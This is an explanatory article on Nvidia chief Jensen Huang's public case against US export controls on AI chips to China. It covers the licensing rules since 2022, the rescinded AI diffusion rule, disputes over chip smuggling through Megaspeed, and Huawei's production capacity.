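# Jensen Huang's public arguments against US AI chip export controls on China

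## What are the controls, and what does Huang want instead?

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the processors that run advanced AI systems. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, and Huang has become the best-known critic of the restrictions. In speeches, on investor calls and before Congress, he has argued that they hurt the United States more than China, because they shut American firms out of a large market and leave it to Chinese chipmakers. The most important of these chipmakers is Huawei, which makes the Ascend line of AI chips.

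Training and running an AI model requires chips that can perform many calculations at the same time. Huang founded Nvidia in 1993 with Chris Malachowsky and Curtis Priem to make graphics chips for video games on personal computers. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), the company moved its investment towards AI after researchers at the University of Toronto used its chips in 2012 to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what is in a photograph. Only a few companies can manufacture AI chips, and the fast memory they need is scarce. A country's compute, the total amount of calculation it can devote to AI, therefore depends heavily on how many of these chips it can buy or make. Restricting chip shipments is one of the few ways a government can slow a rival's AI work, since research papers circulate freely.

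### The rules since 2022

Export controls are rules that ban certain sales abroad or require a government licence for them. The controls on AI chips date from 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department under President Biden began requiring licences to sell certain advanced chips to China. A licence requirement can be close to a ban or fairly loose, depending on how officials treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse a licence unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to grant it, while "case-by-case review" has no such presumption.

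The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it was fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as its leading products but had slower links. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap. It dropped the test of link speed and relied on a measure called total processing performance, or TPP, and a measure of how densely a chip packs that performance. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia then designed the H20, with fast memory but a TPP of only about 2,400, to fit under the new limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration told the company that the H20 needed a licence too. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock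 it could no longer sell, though the government changed its policy within months.

A larger relaxation came after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held a summit in October 2025. By Trump's account, they discussed Chinese purchases of American chips. In December, ABC News reported, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. He called the payment a tariff. The H200 is much stronger than the H20, with a TPP of about 15,800, but it belongs to the generation before Blackwell, Nvidia's best at the time.

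The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the announcement into effect on 15 January 2026. It moved exports to buyers in China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. As written, the conditions are strict. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips meant for the United States. Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what customers in the United States have received. The buyer must screen its own users, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment before it leaves the country.

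After this relaxation, a Chinese company could get a case-by-case review if it ordered H200s for a data centre in Shanghai, but still faced a presumption of denial if it ordered them for one in Malaysia. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) repeated in guidance that exporters need licences to supply companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. Yet the same company could rent the chips in Malaysia. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a 2009 government opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network does not count as an export.

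The November 2026 rule narrows that opening. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence to continue. The requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks what an online shop or social network shows its users. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, at one site or across linked sites. That is roughly 760 H200s, a small installation by the standards of companies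 that train leading models.

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, on the ground that these countries have a high risk of diversion, in which chips are passed to a buyer or country not allowed to have them. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers from restricted countries to have advanced chips made in factories elsewhere. As an "interim final" rule, it has bound companies since 19 November 2026, while the department takes comments until 19 January 2027. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the rule, and its purpose is to bring remote access into line with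 the limits on physical shipments.

### The steps of Huang's argument

Huang's case against tight limits on sales to China has this structure:

1. China will build advanced AI with or without American chips.
2. Chinese buyers who cannot get American chips will use Chinese ones.
3. Those purchases pay for better Chinese chips.
4. Once the chips are good enough, the rest of the world may adopt them too.
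5. The United States should therefore let its companies sell in China, within limits that protect national security.

Huang presented much of this argument to investors in 2025. "Shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad," he told them, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). In written remarks to House lawmakers on 1 December 2026, he said that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry, and that the United States could not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China". EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports his warning that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market.

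Much of Huang's argument depends on developers' habits. Developers write AI programs with tools that suit a particular maker's chips, and most of them learned Nvidia's software, CUDA. Moving to another maker's chips means rewriting code and retraining people. Huang wants the world to stay on what he calls the American technology stack, meaning American chips and the software and developer habits built around them. On this view, selling chips in China brings in revenue and keeps Chinese developers working in an American system, while blocking sales gives them a reason to learn Huawei's.

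Every chip that Nvidia sells in China adds to Chinese compute immediately, while the benefit Huang expects, a weaker Huawei, would come later, if at all. Supporters of the controls would rather keep China short of compute now and accept the risk that its chipmakers grow with less American competition.

Several steps in Huang's argument depend on facts that his critics dispute. If Chinese factories cannot make enough chips, some of the buyers Nvidia has to refuse will go without. If the Chinese government steers companies to domestic chips anyway, American sales will take little revenue from Huawei. Huawei may also be held back more by a lack of equipment than by a lack of money. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to the American lead, and a company that cannot buy the machines gains less from extra income. Even if Huang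 is right on every point, policymakers still have to weigh the benefit of selling the chips against what Chinese laboratories and the Chinese military would do with them in the meantime.

### The AI diffusion rule

The fourth step, about the rest of the world, explains why Huang attacked the AI diffusion rule, which mostly concerned countries other than China. The Biden administration issued the rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, in its last week in office. According to GAO, Congress's audit office, it was published on 15 January 2025, and most companies were due to comply from 15 May.

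The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* divided countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies, among them Japan, Britain and Germany, could buy AI chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo remained barred from buying them. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Singapore, were in a middle tier, limited to roughly 50,000 advanced chips per country up to 2027. Small orders did not count towards the limit, and data centre operators that met American security standards could get more. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed AI models, the learned numbers that make a model work.

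The rule's ceilings on middle-tier countries were meant to limit how many chips, and how much rented computing power, could reach China through them. They were also meant to give those countries a reason to accept American conditions. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, says the rule would ensure access for those "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations".

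Nvidia called the diffusion rule misguided as soon as the administration announced it, and complained that it would control technology already present in ordinary gaming computers. Huang went further in May 2025 at Computex, a trade fair in Taipei, where he said the assumptions behind the rule had proved "fundamentally flawed" and also called the China controls a failure. He chiefly meant the assumption that the United States is the only supplier. By his reasoning, limiting chip sales works only while customers can't buy elsewhere. If Huawei can fill the order, a cap on American chips in Malaysia or Poland gives Huawei an opening, and the sensible policy is to spread American technology as fast as possible.

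The officials who wrote the rule would have denied hoarding anything. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the new licence exceptions would ease exports to destinations that raised no security concerns, and that the rule as a whole would "cultivate secure ecosystems for the responsible diffusion" of AI. Both sides wanted other countries to use American chips, but they disagreed about whether conditions on exports would drive buyers away. That depends on how soon a rival could offer good chips in large numbers. Huang's objection is weak while Huawei has few such chips to export, and gets stronger as it has more.

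The Trump administration sided with Huang on the outcome. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, according to *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), by the law firm Akin Gump. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and trade risks, quotes one of the department's reasons, which was the harm to relations with "dozens of countries" that the rule had put in the second tier. The department told its officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime, but formally removed it only with the November 2026 rule.

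The rule's replacement is less of a victory for Huang than its withdrawal was. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, had listed replacing the global system with controls on Southeast Asia and other smuggling hotspots as one option, and the administration did something close to that. All five countries that now need licences had been in the middle tier. The government gave up the worldwide ceilings but still has the concern that motivated them, that chips sold to third countries can end up being used for China's benefit.

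### Huang's position in December 2026

Huang set out his current view as three principles in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), which he submitted to the Senate Banking Committee for its 3 December hearing. The first is that the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure "is built on American technology". The second is that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and be able to get more of them than any other country. The third is that open models, which anyone can download and run, are important to America's freedom to innovate.

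In the principle about getting the best chips first, Huang concedes that China should wait and should have fewer, but he leaves open how long the wait should be and how large the gap. The January 2026 rule, with its 50% cap and its protection for American orders, fits this principle well. A total ban on sales to China would fit it too, so the principle gives no reason to sell there. The reason has to come from his wish to see the world's infrastructure built on American technology, and only if "the world" includes China. Huang did not spell that out for the senators, and his statement mentions neither Huawei nor the H200. He was more direct in the remarks he had sent to the House two days earlier. ABC News reported that he accepted that national security requires some limits on chip sales, and argued that within those limits the country gains when American firms compete with foreign rivals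 and win.

Huang does not oppose export controls as such. He told the Senate that national security comes first, that the government sets policy and Nvidia must comply with it fully, and that diversion "is not acceptable". *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also said at the hearing that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them. He disagrees with supporters of tighter controls about what the controls should restrict, and in particular whether they should allow sales of chips like the H200.

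Nvidia stands to earn a great deal if Huang wins. He put China's AI market at $50 billion when he complained to investors that it was "effectively closed to U.S. industry", and in his argument, what serves the national interest nearly always serves Nvidia's sales too. The company has not always acted on that commercial interest. ABC News noted that in the 11 days in November 2026 between the announcement of Huang's resignation and his reinstatement, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the H200 to China. According to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him at the hearing of raising Nvidia's profits for years at the expense of "America's national security". Representative John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, has asked whether a woman with whom Huang had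 an affair, and whom press reports link to Chinese intelligence, influenced Nvidia's thinking and, through it, US export policy.

An interest this large is a good reason to check Huang's figures and to notice which facts he leaves out, but it does not settle whether he is right. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. He has an interest too, because his company competes with Chinese developers who would use those chips. Neither man's interest determines whether Huawei grows faster with Nvidia in the Chinese market or out of it.

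## Did the controls fail, as Huang said at Computex 2025?

Huang told reporters in Taipei on 21 May 2025, during Computex, "I think, all in all, the export control was a failure." He said Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95% when Joe Biden became president to 50% a little over four years later. Vaid (2025), in *US export curbs on AI chips to China 'a failure'*, reports his explanation that Chinese companies take the "second best" option when they can't buy from Nvidia. Huang added that the controls had given China's chipmakers "the spirit, the energy and the government support to accelerate their development".

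Nvidia had also just lost its H20 sales in China. *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025) gives the write-off as $5.5 billion, the figure in the company's April filing, but Nvidia eventually took a smaller charge. Huang gave a still lower figure for Nvidia's share of the Chinese market in October 2025, when he told investors it had gone from 95% to zero.

Biden took office in January 2021, 21 months before the first controls on AI chips. The fall to 50% may therefore include business that Nvidia lost before the controls Huang blames for it.

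### What the market share figures measure

Calling the controls a failure could mean that American companies lost sales, that Chinese chipmakers advanced faster, that China got as much compute as it would have had anyway, or that Chinese buyers evaded the rules. Huang's figures measure lost sales. They also give some indirect support to his point about Chinese chipmakers, since other companies supplied the half of the market that Nvidia did not. But they don't show whether those companies grew faster than they would have without the controls, and they provide no evidence about compute or evasion.

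Nvidia would lose at least as much if the controls were working perfectly, because they were meant to block sales. When they began in 2022, a spokesperson told Reuters that the aim was to "keep advanced technologies out of the wrong hands". Nvidia's losses are a cost of the policy and should be counted in judging it, but they don't show that the controls failed.

An invented example illustrates how little a supplier's market share reveals about a country's compute. Suppose that all AI chips are equally powerful, and that a country buys 100,000 of them in a year, nearly all from one foreign supplier. The supplier's share could later fall to 50% in very different ways:

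| Illustration | Foreign chips | Local chips | Total bought | Foreign share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 95% |
| Later year, growing market | 95,000 | 95,000 | 190,000 | 50% |
| Later year, shrinking market | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 50% |

In the growing market, the foreign supplier sells as many chips as before, and the country buys nearly twice as much compute. The supplier's sales collapse in the shrinking market, where the country buys a fifth as much compute as before. Even the growing market would not prove that export controls had failed. If the country would have bought 400,000 chips without them, the controls have cut its purchases by more than half.

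### How short of chips is China?

Companies rarely publish how many AI chips they own, so outsiders must estimate each country's compute. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI surveyed about 500 AI supercomputers and found that the United States hosted roughly 75% of their combined performance and China 15%. The survey covered only a minority of the world's AI computing power. It also sorted machines by location, so chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia or Singapore did not count toward China's share. The true gap could be quite different, but only large omissions would close a ratio of five to one.

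Gregory Allen thinks the controls contributed significantly to America's lead in AI. He was director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's AI centre and now advises the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that compute was the largest single advantage the United States had over China in AI. He said it is "possible, perhaps even likely" that the first cluster of a million AI chips would be built in China if the Biden administration had not blocked the chips. The largest cluster in March 2025 had just over 200,000.

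Allen relied partly on remarks by Chinese executives. In the same month that Huang spoke in Taipei, Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, said the most severe problem was the limited supply of graphics cards and computing resources. Wang expected tighter American controls to widen the gap with the United States in the short term. Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of the AI developer DeepSeek, had said in July 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were the problem and that "money has never been the problem for us".

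Liang also estimated that the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power as rivals with unrestricted chips to get the same result. Allen attributes this to training on the H800, which has slower links than the H100.

Wang and Liang would both like to buy more chips, and a shortage is a convenient explanation for trailing American rivals. Their remarks also predate the January 2026 rule that opened the way for H200 sales. Even so, the remarks are hard to reconcile with the idea that the controls made no difference to China's compute.

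On the point about shortages, Huang said in Taipei that "AI researchers are still doing AI research in China" and that "if they don't have enough Nvidia, they will use their own." Chinese developers do use Chinese chips, but his reply leaves out how many they can get and how good the chips are. A company that replaces 10,000 Nvidia chips with 4,000 weaker Chinese ones has much less compute.

Allen's claim about the million-chip cluster has weaknesses too. American companies would probably have more compute than Chinese ones even without the controls, since Allen cites an expectation that five of them alone would put more than $450 billion into AI in 2026. At the prices he gives, a million leading chips would cost between $25 billion and $60 billion, and he doesn't identify a Chinese buyer that would have paid that. There is much better evidence for the narrower claim that the controls left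 Chinese developers with fewer and worse chips than they wanted. So the controls did not fail, if failure means that they put no real limit on China's compute.

### Did the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Allen accepts part of Huang's claim that the controls spurred China's chipmakers. He told the senators that American restrictions, beginning with those on the telecoms company ZTE in April 2018, made a "massive impression" on Chinese leaders. Beijing directed local governments to do all they could to promote the industry. In 2019 Yangtze Memory, a memory-chip maker, began a campaign to remove American technology from its operations, and more than 800 people from the company and its suppliers worked on it full time.

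No significant American controls applied to Yangtze Memory when it started the campaign. Allen concludes that the company acted out of fear of future controls. This supports Huang's view that restrictions motivate Chinese firms, but it also weakens the case for relaxing the restrictions. If fear of being cut off was enough to start the campaign, a Chinese company offered American chips today still has reason to prepare for Washington to block them later.

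A firm determined to replace American technology may still lack the means. In mid-2019 Huawei launched an AI chip that TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, made for it on a 7-nanometre process, then among the most advanced. Nvidia did not sell a 7-nanometre AI chip until 2020. The first Trump administration then cut Huawei's AI chips off from TSMC for a time, and Allen counts Nvidia among the "major beneficiaries". Huang measures Nvidia's decline from its 95% share in early 2021, just after the American government had set back Nvidia's main Chinese rival, so export controls may have contributed to that share.

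Allen also points to industries where the United States applied no controls. China came to dominate solar cells and the equipment for making them. In electric vehicles, Tesla's Shanghai factory helped build up a network of Chinese suppliers that now also sell to Tesla's competitors. He argues from these cases that foreign companies can help Chinese rivals grow by doing business in China, and that it is "simply wrong" to assume that controls always speed up China's progress and exports always slow it down.

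The Tesla case fits chipmaking equipment better than it fits chips. Tesla manufactured in China and brought local suppliers into its operations, much as equipment makers have trained the staff of Chinese chip factories. Nvidia, by contrast, would be selling finished processors. Allen's submarine comparison has a similar problem. He asked the senators to imagine the United States selling nuclear submarines to China, and predicted that China would buy them, copy them and keep supporting its own shipyards. But a submarine has no equivalent of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, which Huang hopes Chinese developers will find hard to leave.

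Allen's evidence shows that China wanted its own chip industry before the 2022 controls and would pursue one whatever Washington did. Huang is probably right that the controls strengthened that wish. It is much less clear whether they led China to make good chips sooner, because the 2022 rules also restricted chipmaking equipment, and those limits slow the same companies that the chip limits encourage.

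### Smuggling and military use

Smuggled chips add to China's compute without appearing in Nvidia's Chinese sales. If many chips are smuggled, Nvidia's real share of the chips in China is higher than Huang's figures, and the controls have been less effective than they appear from official sales.

In 2025 Huang said, not under oath, that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority. This was hard to reconcile with his claim that the controls had failed, because if no chips were being diverted, the rules were at least keeping Nvidia's best products out of China. In March 2025, Singaporean authorities had already arrested several people for allegedly smuggling Nvidia chips to China, as *Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were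 diverted to China* (Deutscher, 2026) notes.

Huang dropped the denial when two House committees questioned him under oath on 1 December 2026, but lawmakers described his answers differently. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang "now agrees that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China". According to the more cautious Republican summary, Huang said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them, called it a "complex problem", and would not say whether he stood by his earlier statement.

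The committees released the transcript three days later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) lists an excerpt in which Huang, after repeated questions, admits there is evidence of smuggling. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) adds that he agreed on the need to combat smuggling and have strong licensing rules for advanced chips.

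Huang went a little further in his written statement to the Senate on 3 December, saying he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling" and asking for a partnership between industry and government. Nvidia has built a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggled chips. According to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Acknowledged Chip Diversion to China* (2026), the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and Nvidia will require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use it to verify where their chips are.

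He also became less certain about military use. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) reports that he used to say he was certain China was not using American chips to train its weapons. In July 2025 he told CNN that China's military could not rely on American technology because Washington might cut off the supply at any time. That gives an army a reason not to depend on Nvidia, but it would not stop the army from using whatever Nvidia chips it could get.

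Huang told the House that he was not aware that the Chinese military used Nvidia chips, was not familiar with the military uses of his products, and would defer to the government. According to the list of excerpts, he also said he did not know whether Nvidia was helping China train AI models on its Blackwell chips, and that it would be good for America to sell Blackwells to China. His answers leave the question of military use open, but his earlier assurance is no longer a reason to be relaxed about it.

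### Megaspeed

Most of the questions about smuggling concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips and rented out computing power. Alice Huang was once its majority owner. American officials suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies.

As late as October 2026, Huang was vouching for Megaspeed. Slashdot's *The Most Glaring Contradiction in Jensen Huang's Testimony* (2026), which excerpts a New York Times report, reports his claim that Nvidia had studied every use Megaspeed made of its chips and "counted every one". Two months later, according to the Republican summary, he could not tell the House how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had carried out or why the sales had stopped. He repeatedly named Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, as the person responsible. The summary also says he didn't know Nvidia's revenue from Megaspeed,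 but *Jensen Huang transcript shows ‘a willful blindness’, House chairs say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports from the transcript that he put the sales at "a few billion dollars".

The most serious evidence comes from press investigations in late November and early December 2026. Bloomberg reported, based on regulatory filings, that a Chinese data-centre campus linked to Megaspeed held smuggled Nvidia chips, and that a company controlled by Alice Huang owned at least some of them. *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the data centre is in Shanghai and the chips are Blackwells. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. The New York Times reported that Nvidia sold Megaspeed more than $800 million of chips after putting the company on an internal "block list".

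Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Huang about that list on 3 December. In the transcript *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026), Huang answers that Nvidia did not block Megaspeed because of who owned it, and that he remembered it as a Singaporean company with a Singaporean owner. Gallego told Huang that he had "sold out" the country, perhaps unintentionally, to keep Nvidia's share price high.

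Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, said that if Huang's answers were truthful, they revealed "willful blindness" to the military importance of his chips. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called Megaspeed "the vector where a lot of these chips went through". In the Senate, Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of repeatedly lying to the public and investors to justify his sales to China, according to Hendrix. Huang rejected that accusation. *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* (Bell, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I made statements that were truthful".

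His denial changed between the two hearings. *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026) reports that on Tuesday he said in his prepared remarks that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China". On Thursday he told senators that he "did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips", that he had seen the press reports, and that he wanted to get to the bottom of them. On both days he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. That could be true even if large numbers of chips reached China, because it concerns only what Nvidia believed when it made the sales.

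On 25 November the Commerce Department added seven entities related to Megaspeed, in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, to its Entity List of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods. By default, it will now refuse them licences. Officials can list a company because they fear diversion, without proving that any took place, so the listing is weaker evidence than a conviction. Megaspeed remains under investigation. Huang has admitted that some Nvidia chips have been smuggled to China, but this does not establish that Megaspeed diverted them, that Nvidia knew, or how many of the chips behind those "few billion dollars" of sales ended up there.

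## Would selling American chips hold Huawei back?

Huang has named Huawei as the main winner from the controls since at least spring 2025. After Washington restricted the H20 that April, he said Huawei had "made enormous progress in the last several years", according to The Nightly's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China is ‘right behind’ in AI*. On 1 May he told members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee that limiting Nvidia's exports to China could leave a gap for Huawei to fill, as GuruFocus' *Nvidia Faces $5.5 Billion Hit as Huang Flags Huawei AI Challenge* (2025) reports.

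A year later Huang said this had happened. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'* quotes him in May 2026 as saying that Huawei had had a record year, was "flourishing in our absence" and was exporting its technology to compete with American companies. He told CNBC that Nvidia had "largely conceded" China to Huawei, according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang*. In his House statement of 1 December 2026, he wrote that "we cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G", comparing AI chips with mobile networks.

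### How a closed market could help Huawei

Huang fears that Chinese buyers whom Nvidia has to turn away will strengthen Huawei by ordering from it instead. Their money pays for the design of the next chip, and larger production runs help the factories reduce defects. As the customers' programmers move their programs from CUDA to Ascend chips, they find faults in Huawei's software and build tools that later customers can reuse. A few years of this would erode the advantage that CUDA gives Nvidia. Huawei could then offer better chips and software abroad, having covered much of their development cost through sales in China.

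In May 2025, Huang estimated China's AI market at $50 billion, which indicates how much money could go into this process. But that is what Chinese buyers might spend, and Huawei can earn only the part it can supply chips for. Nvidia needs the Chinese market less than it did. Its data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in the single quarter that ended in October 2026.

The comparison with 5G concerns the last step, Huawei's expansion abroad. Huawei became the world's largest supplier of mobile network equipment when no large American company sold a full range of it. Washington then spent years trying to persuade its allies to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks. EconoTimes reports that Huang told the House a protected Chinese market would let Huawei expand its scale, technologies and standards in AI. Other countries might then choose Huawei's AI data centres as they once chose its networks.

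The history of 5G only partly fits Huang's argument. Huawei built its telecoms business while it could still buy American components freely, since Washington did not put the company on its trade blacklist until May 2019. David Feith, who is now at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, previously worked on technology and national security at the National Security Council. In *AI and the American Dream*, his June testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) counts telecoms among the industries that China built up without comparable American export controls. On his reading, access to American technology did nothing to hold Huawei back in telecoms. Buyers of 5G equipment also lacked an American alternative, whereas buyers of AI chips outside China can usually turn to Nvidia, whatever the United States decides about sales to China.

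### How good are Huawei's chips, and how many can it make?

Feith told the senators that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Chris McGuire, a former American official who worked on AI policy, made that forecast by comparing the two companies' published plans. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, had been on sale for three months when Feith testified, and he said it still trailed Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. The H200 is an H100 with larger and faster memory, so the 950PR trails that too.

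According to the specifications Huawei announced in September 2025, its 950PR calculates faster than the H20 but has slower memory. The 950PR has a TPP of about 8,000, more than three times the H20's, but its memory moves about 1.6 terabytes of data per second, compared with 4 for the H20. Calculating speed matters most for training a model, while memory speed often limits how quickly the finished model answers users. A Chinese company could therefore prefer Huawei's chip for training and still want H20s for running the finished model.

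Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend chips, while Nvidia's NVL72 links 72 Blackwell chips. According to press reports, White House officials who favoured selling the H200 had concluded that Huawei's system performed as well as Nvidia's. The House Select Committee on China (2025) challenged that assessment in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Even if the officials were right, each Ascend chip did less than a fifth of the work of a Blackwell chip, which is close to what Feith says. The larger disagreement is about how many chips Huawei can make.

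The White House reportedly expected Huawei's capacity for one model, the Ascend 910C, to rise to "a few million" chips in 2026. Feith cited a far lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which measures output in equivalents of the B300, one of Nvidia's strongest Blackwell chips. It put Huawei's production for the year at 62,000 to 160,000 of these, and American production at about 6.89 million. Feith's ratio of five to eight Huawei chips per leading Nvidia chip allows a rough comparison of the two forecasts:

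| Forecast for 2026 | Huawei chips | B300-equivalents | Compared with American output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | 310,000 to 1.3 million | 62,000 to 160,000 | 1% to 2% |
| White House, reading "a few million" as 3 million | 3 million | 375,000 to 600,000 | 5% to 9% |

The two forecasts differ by a factor of several, but in both, Huawei makes less than a tenth as much AI computing capacity as American companies do. It has few chips to spare, and each one it sells abroad leaves one fewer for Chinese buyers. Huang is right that Huawei wants foreign customers, but at this level of output it could supply only a small part of world demand.

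Huawei's first constraint is access to chip factories. The most advanced ones print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and Feith says American cooperation with the Netherlands since 2019 has kept China from making advanced chips at scale. Yao Shunyu, chief scientist at Tencent, said in January 2026 that "the main bottleneck is production capacity". Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, quotes the remark in his congressional testimony, *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (FDD, 2026). The second constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The United States has restricted its sale to China since December 2024, so Huawei depends largely on stockpiles and Chinese-made memory.

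These limits weaken Huang's case for selling now. Allen's figures imply a price of $25,000 to $60,000 for a leading chip. At those prices, Huawei's 2026 output, as estimated by the Institute for Progress, would be worth between $1.6 billion and $9.6 billion. Chinese buyers have little choice and may pay more for the same performance, but Huawei still could not come close to filling a $50 billion market. Because Huawei would have more orders than chips, it would not lose revenue when a waiting customer bought from Nvidia.

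If Huawei's factories catch up, sales to its Chinese customers will matter more, and extra income could help the factories catch up. Feith himself complains that the equipment controls are loose, and that China still buys enormous volumes of chipmaking machines from Japanese and Dutch suppliers and from American firms that export from other countries. Huawei's partners can therefore use some extra money to add capacity. But any income Huawei gains from Nvidia's absence adds to government funding that is already very large. Pottinger (2026) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Beijing set aside nearly $70 billion for the chip industry in December 2025, on top of an estimated $145 billion since 2014.

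Huang's point about programmers is stronger, because subsidies cannot easily replace the work of thousands of demanding users. But the controls have not pushed everyone to Huawei. Feith cites an estimate by Epoch AI that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, about 660,000, would be roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The people who program those chips probably still use CUDA.

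### Can Chinese buyers become dependent on Nvidia?

Huang and his allies expect chip sales to take orders from Huawei, and they also want Chinese companies to come to rely on American technology. ABC News reports that members of the Trump administration back his argument. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to the American technology stack. Louis-Vincent Gave, co-founder of the financial firm Gavekal, compared the strategy to a drug dealer's. He said on Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* podcast that Nvidia wants to "hook" China, "and then once they're hooked up, we have power ...".

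That power would come from the threat to stop supplies. The more Chinese companies rely on Nvidia, the more a cut-off would hurt them, and Chinese officials can see this as clearly as Gave can. Wei Shaojun, vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told state media in January 2026 that China would remain determined to innovate independently even if it let Nvidia chips in. He said the purpose of importing technology was "to catch up better" and eventually to take the lead. Wei speaks for an industry that wants continued state support, so he would probably say this in any case, but Beijing's spending is consistent with what he said.

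Dario Amodei made the same objection in a January 2026 blog post, which ABC News quotes. "We cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips," he wrote, because they were determined to develop their own industry regardless. He expects that to take many years and thinks chip sales would give China "a big boost" in the meantime. His policy statement of 27 July opposed selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them. He argued that China could use the chips immediately and use the equipment to end its need for American chips.

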